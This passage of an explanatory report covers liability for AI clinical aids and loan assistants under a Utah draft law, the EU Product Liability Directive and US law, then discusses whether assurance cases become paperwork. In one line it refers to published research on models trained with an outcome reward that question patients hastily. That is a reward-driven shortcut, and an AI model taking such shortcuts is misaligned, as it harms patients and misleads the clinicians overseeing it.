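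Utah may go further with a draft law that its AI office and a state legislator posted on November 24, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). An "assistive" system, such as one that suggests a diagnosis, could take no clinical action without a licensed provider's "affirmative decision". If a system acts without meaningful review, the company would be liable as a provider, with no protection from malpractice claims. Meaningful review would require a provider to evaluate each output for the specific patient before that patient receives it, so releasing a batch of prepared letters would not qualify. The state has invited comments, and the draft could change considerably before the 2027 session.

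### Liability in the European Union

From December 9, 2026, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) makes it easier for an injured patient to claim compensation from a software maker. It expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. The patient must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

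The patient could claim against the aid's vendor and, if the reasoning model was defective, against its developer as the maker of a component. Each may have to pay the full amount, and neither can limit its liability to the patient by contract. A developer that supplies its model as free and open-source software outside any commercial activity is exempt. If a vendor builds such a model into a product, the vendor alone is liable for the model's defects.

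#### Human review is a limited defense

The directive's recitals state that warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, so a vendor may not escape liability by instructing clinicians to check every recommendation. The recitals also state that foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a machine operator's loss of concentration. A court could reasonably apply this to clinicians who skim the aid's advice, especially now that trials have shown how often reviewers miss errors. A clinician's mistake does not reduce what the vendor owes the patient, although the vendor may try to recover part of the money from the clinic under national law.

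It is harder to tell whether one wrong recommendation shows a defect. An aid that misses one heart attack in 500 might be safer than the clinic's staff, and people may not be entitled to expect better. The directive does not set an acceptable error rate, so courts will have to decide, and a vendor's assurance case is likely to be important evidence.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

A patient with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which may include documents the company has to compile for the purpose. A lawsuit could therefore reveal the training reward after the vendor refused to tell the clinic about it. Courts must limit disclosure to what is necessary and protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, or if the patient shows that the product breached a mandatory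 safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the patient suffered.

A patient may still be unable to explain how a reasoning model went wrong. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption. The company can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, though countries may remove this defense for some products. A developer would struggle to use this defense for a fault already described in published research, such as hasty questioning by models trained with an outcome reward.

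#### Updates, hospitals and older products

Makers remain liable for defects that arise from updates they control. A substantial modification counts as a new product, so a major update after December 9 could bring an aid sold in 2025 under the new rules. A hospital normally counts as a user, but it may become a manufacturer if it develops its own aid or substantially modifies someone else's. Turning a chart-summarizing assistant into a diagnostic tool might count as a substantial modification, because it changes the product's purpose and adds a risk. A patient can still sue the hospital or clinician for negligence under national law.

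Some national laws may not be ready. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had completed theirs, and five countries had made no known public progress, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). If a country is late, a patient generally cannot enforce the EU directive directly against a private company and must rely on existing national law.

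#### Why the directive does little for borrowers

The loan assistant is also software, but the directive compensates only natural persons, and only for injury, property damage and lost or corrupted personal data. It excludes property used only for professional purposes and does not allow claims for financial loss or discrimination alone. A bakery that is wrongly refused a loan would have to claim on another basis, such as contract or discrimination law.

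In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate AI liability proposal that would have helped people prove fault-based claims, including claims against organizations that use AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reported in October that EU lawmakers were divided over reviving such rules.

### Liability in the United States

US law varies by state and gives less certain answers. In a malpractice case, a court asks whether the clinician met the standard of care. Following the aid is not a defense in itself, and ignoring correct advice might count against the clinician. Courts have not settled how much weight to give a reasoning model's advice. A clinic can also be liable for its employees and for its own careless choices, such as using the aid on patients the vendor excluded.

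Patients may sue the vendor too, though courts have disagreed over whether software is a product under product liability law. FDA's full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims about a device's safety, but its more common clearance process usually does not. Vendors of software that is exempt from device regulation have no FDA approval to use as a defense against these claims.

For loans, the bank is the creditor and remains responsible for discrimination and for inaccurate refusal notices, whoever built the assistant. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an applicant can recover actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages in an individual case. The bank can try to negotiate a contract that requires its vendor to reimburse it, but a small bank may have little bargaining power.

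### Whether assurance cases become paperwork

Critics say that organizations often write assurance cases to justify decisions they have already made. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the safety case, completed in 2005, had missed the danger. The people who prepared it had assumed the aircraft was safe, and had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified.

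Leveson (2011), in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, argues that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead try to show that it is unsafe. This criticism applies directly to the clinic if it has already signed a three-year contract and trained its staff. Leveson also notes that researchers had done little to test whether safety cases work.

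Independent review, the usual safeguard, failed in the Nimrod case because the independent adviser did not do the job properly. Review is more likely to help if the reviewers can stop the launch and someone outside the project chooses them. Written defeaters help more directly with the bias Leveson describes, because authors must record how each claim could be wrong. An author can still list only the easy defeaters, so the clinic should ask an emergency physician and a data specialist who had no part in the purchase to add their own before they read the authors' answers.

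Publishing an assurance case lets outsiders look for mistakes, and at least one medical example is encouraging. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a reinforcement-learning system that recommends treatment for sepsis. They defined four hazardous situations and found that the system made fewer hazardous choices than clinicians in three of them. This analysis led them to change the training reward to discourage such choices, and the retrained system was safer without performing worse. The study used past records, so it does not show that patients would benefit.

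Companies have reason not to follow this example, because a published case may reveal trade secrets and a list of open defeaters could help a patient who sues. The EU's disclosure rules weaken the second reason, since a court may order the company to produce the list anyway. Companies could publish the claims, the strength of the evidence and the open defeaters, and show the confidential details only to assessors.

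An organization can also check whether its own assurance cases affect decisions. If every case in five years has ended in approval on the planned date, with no change to the product or its use, the cases probably have no effect. The clinic's board can test its reviewers by changing one figure in a copy of the case, such as 630 emergencies to 63, and seeing whether any of them object.
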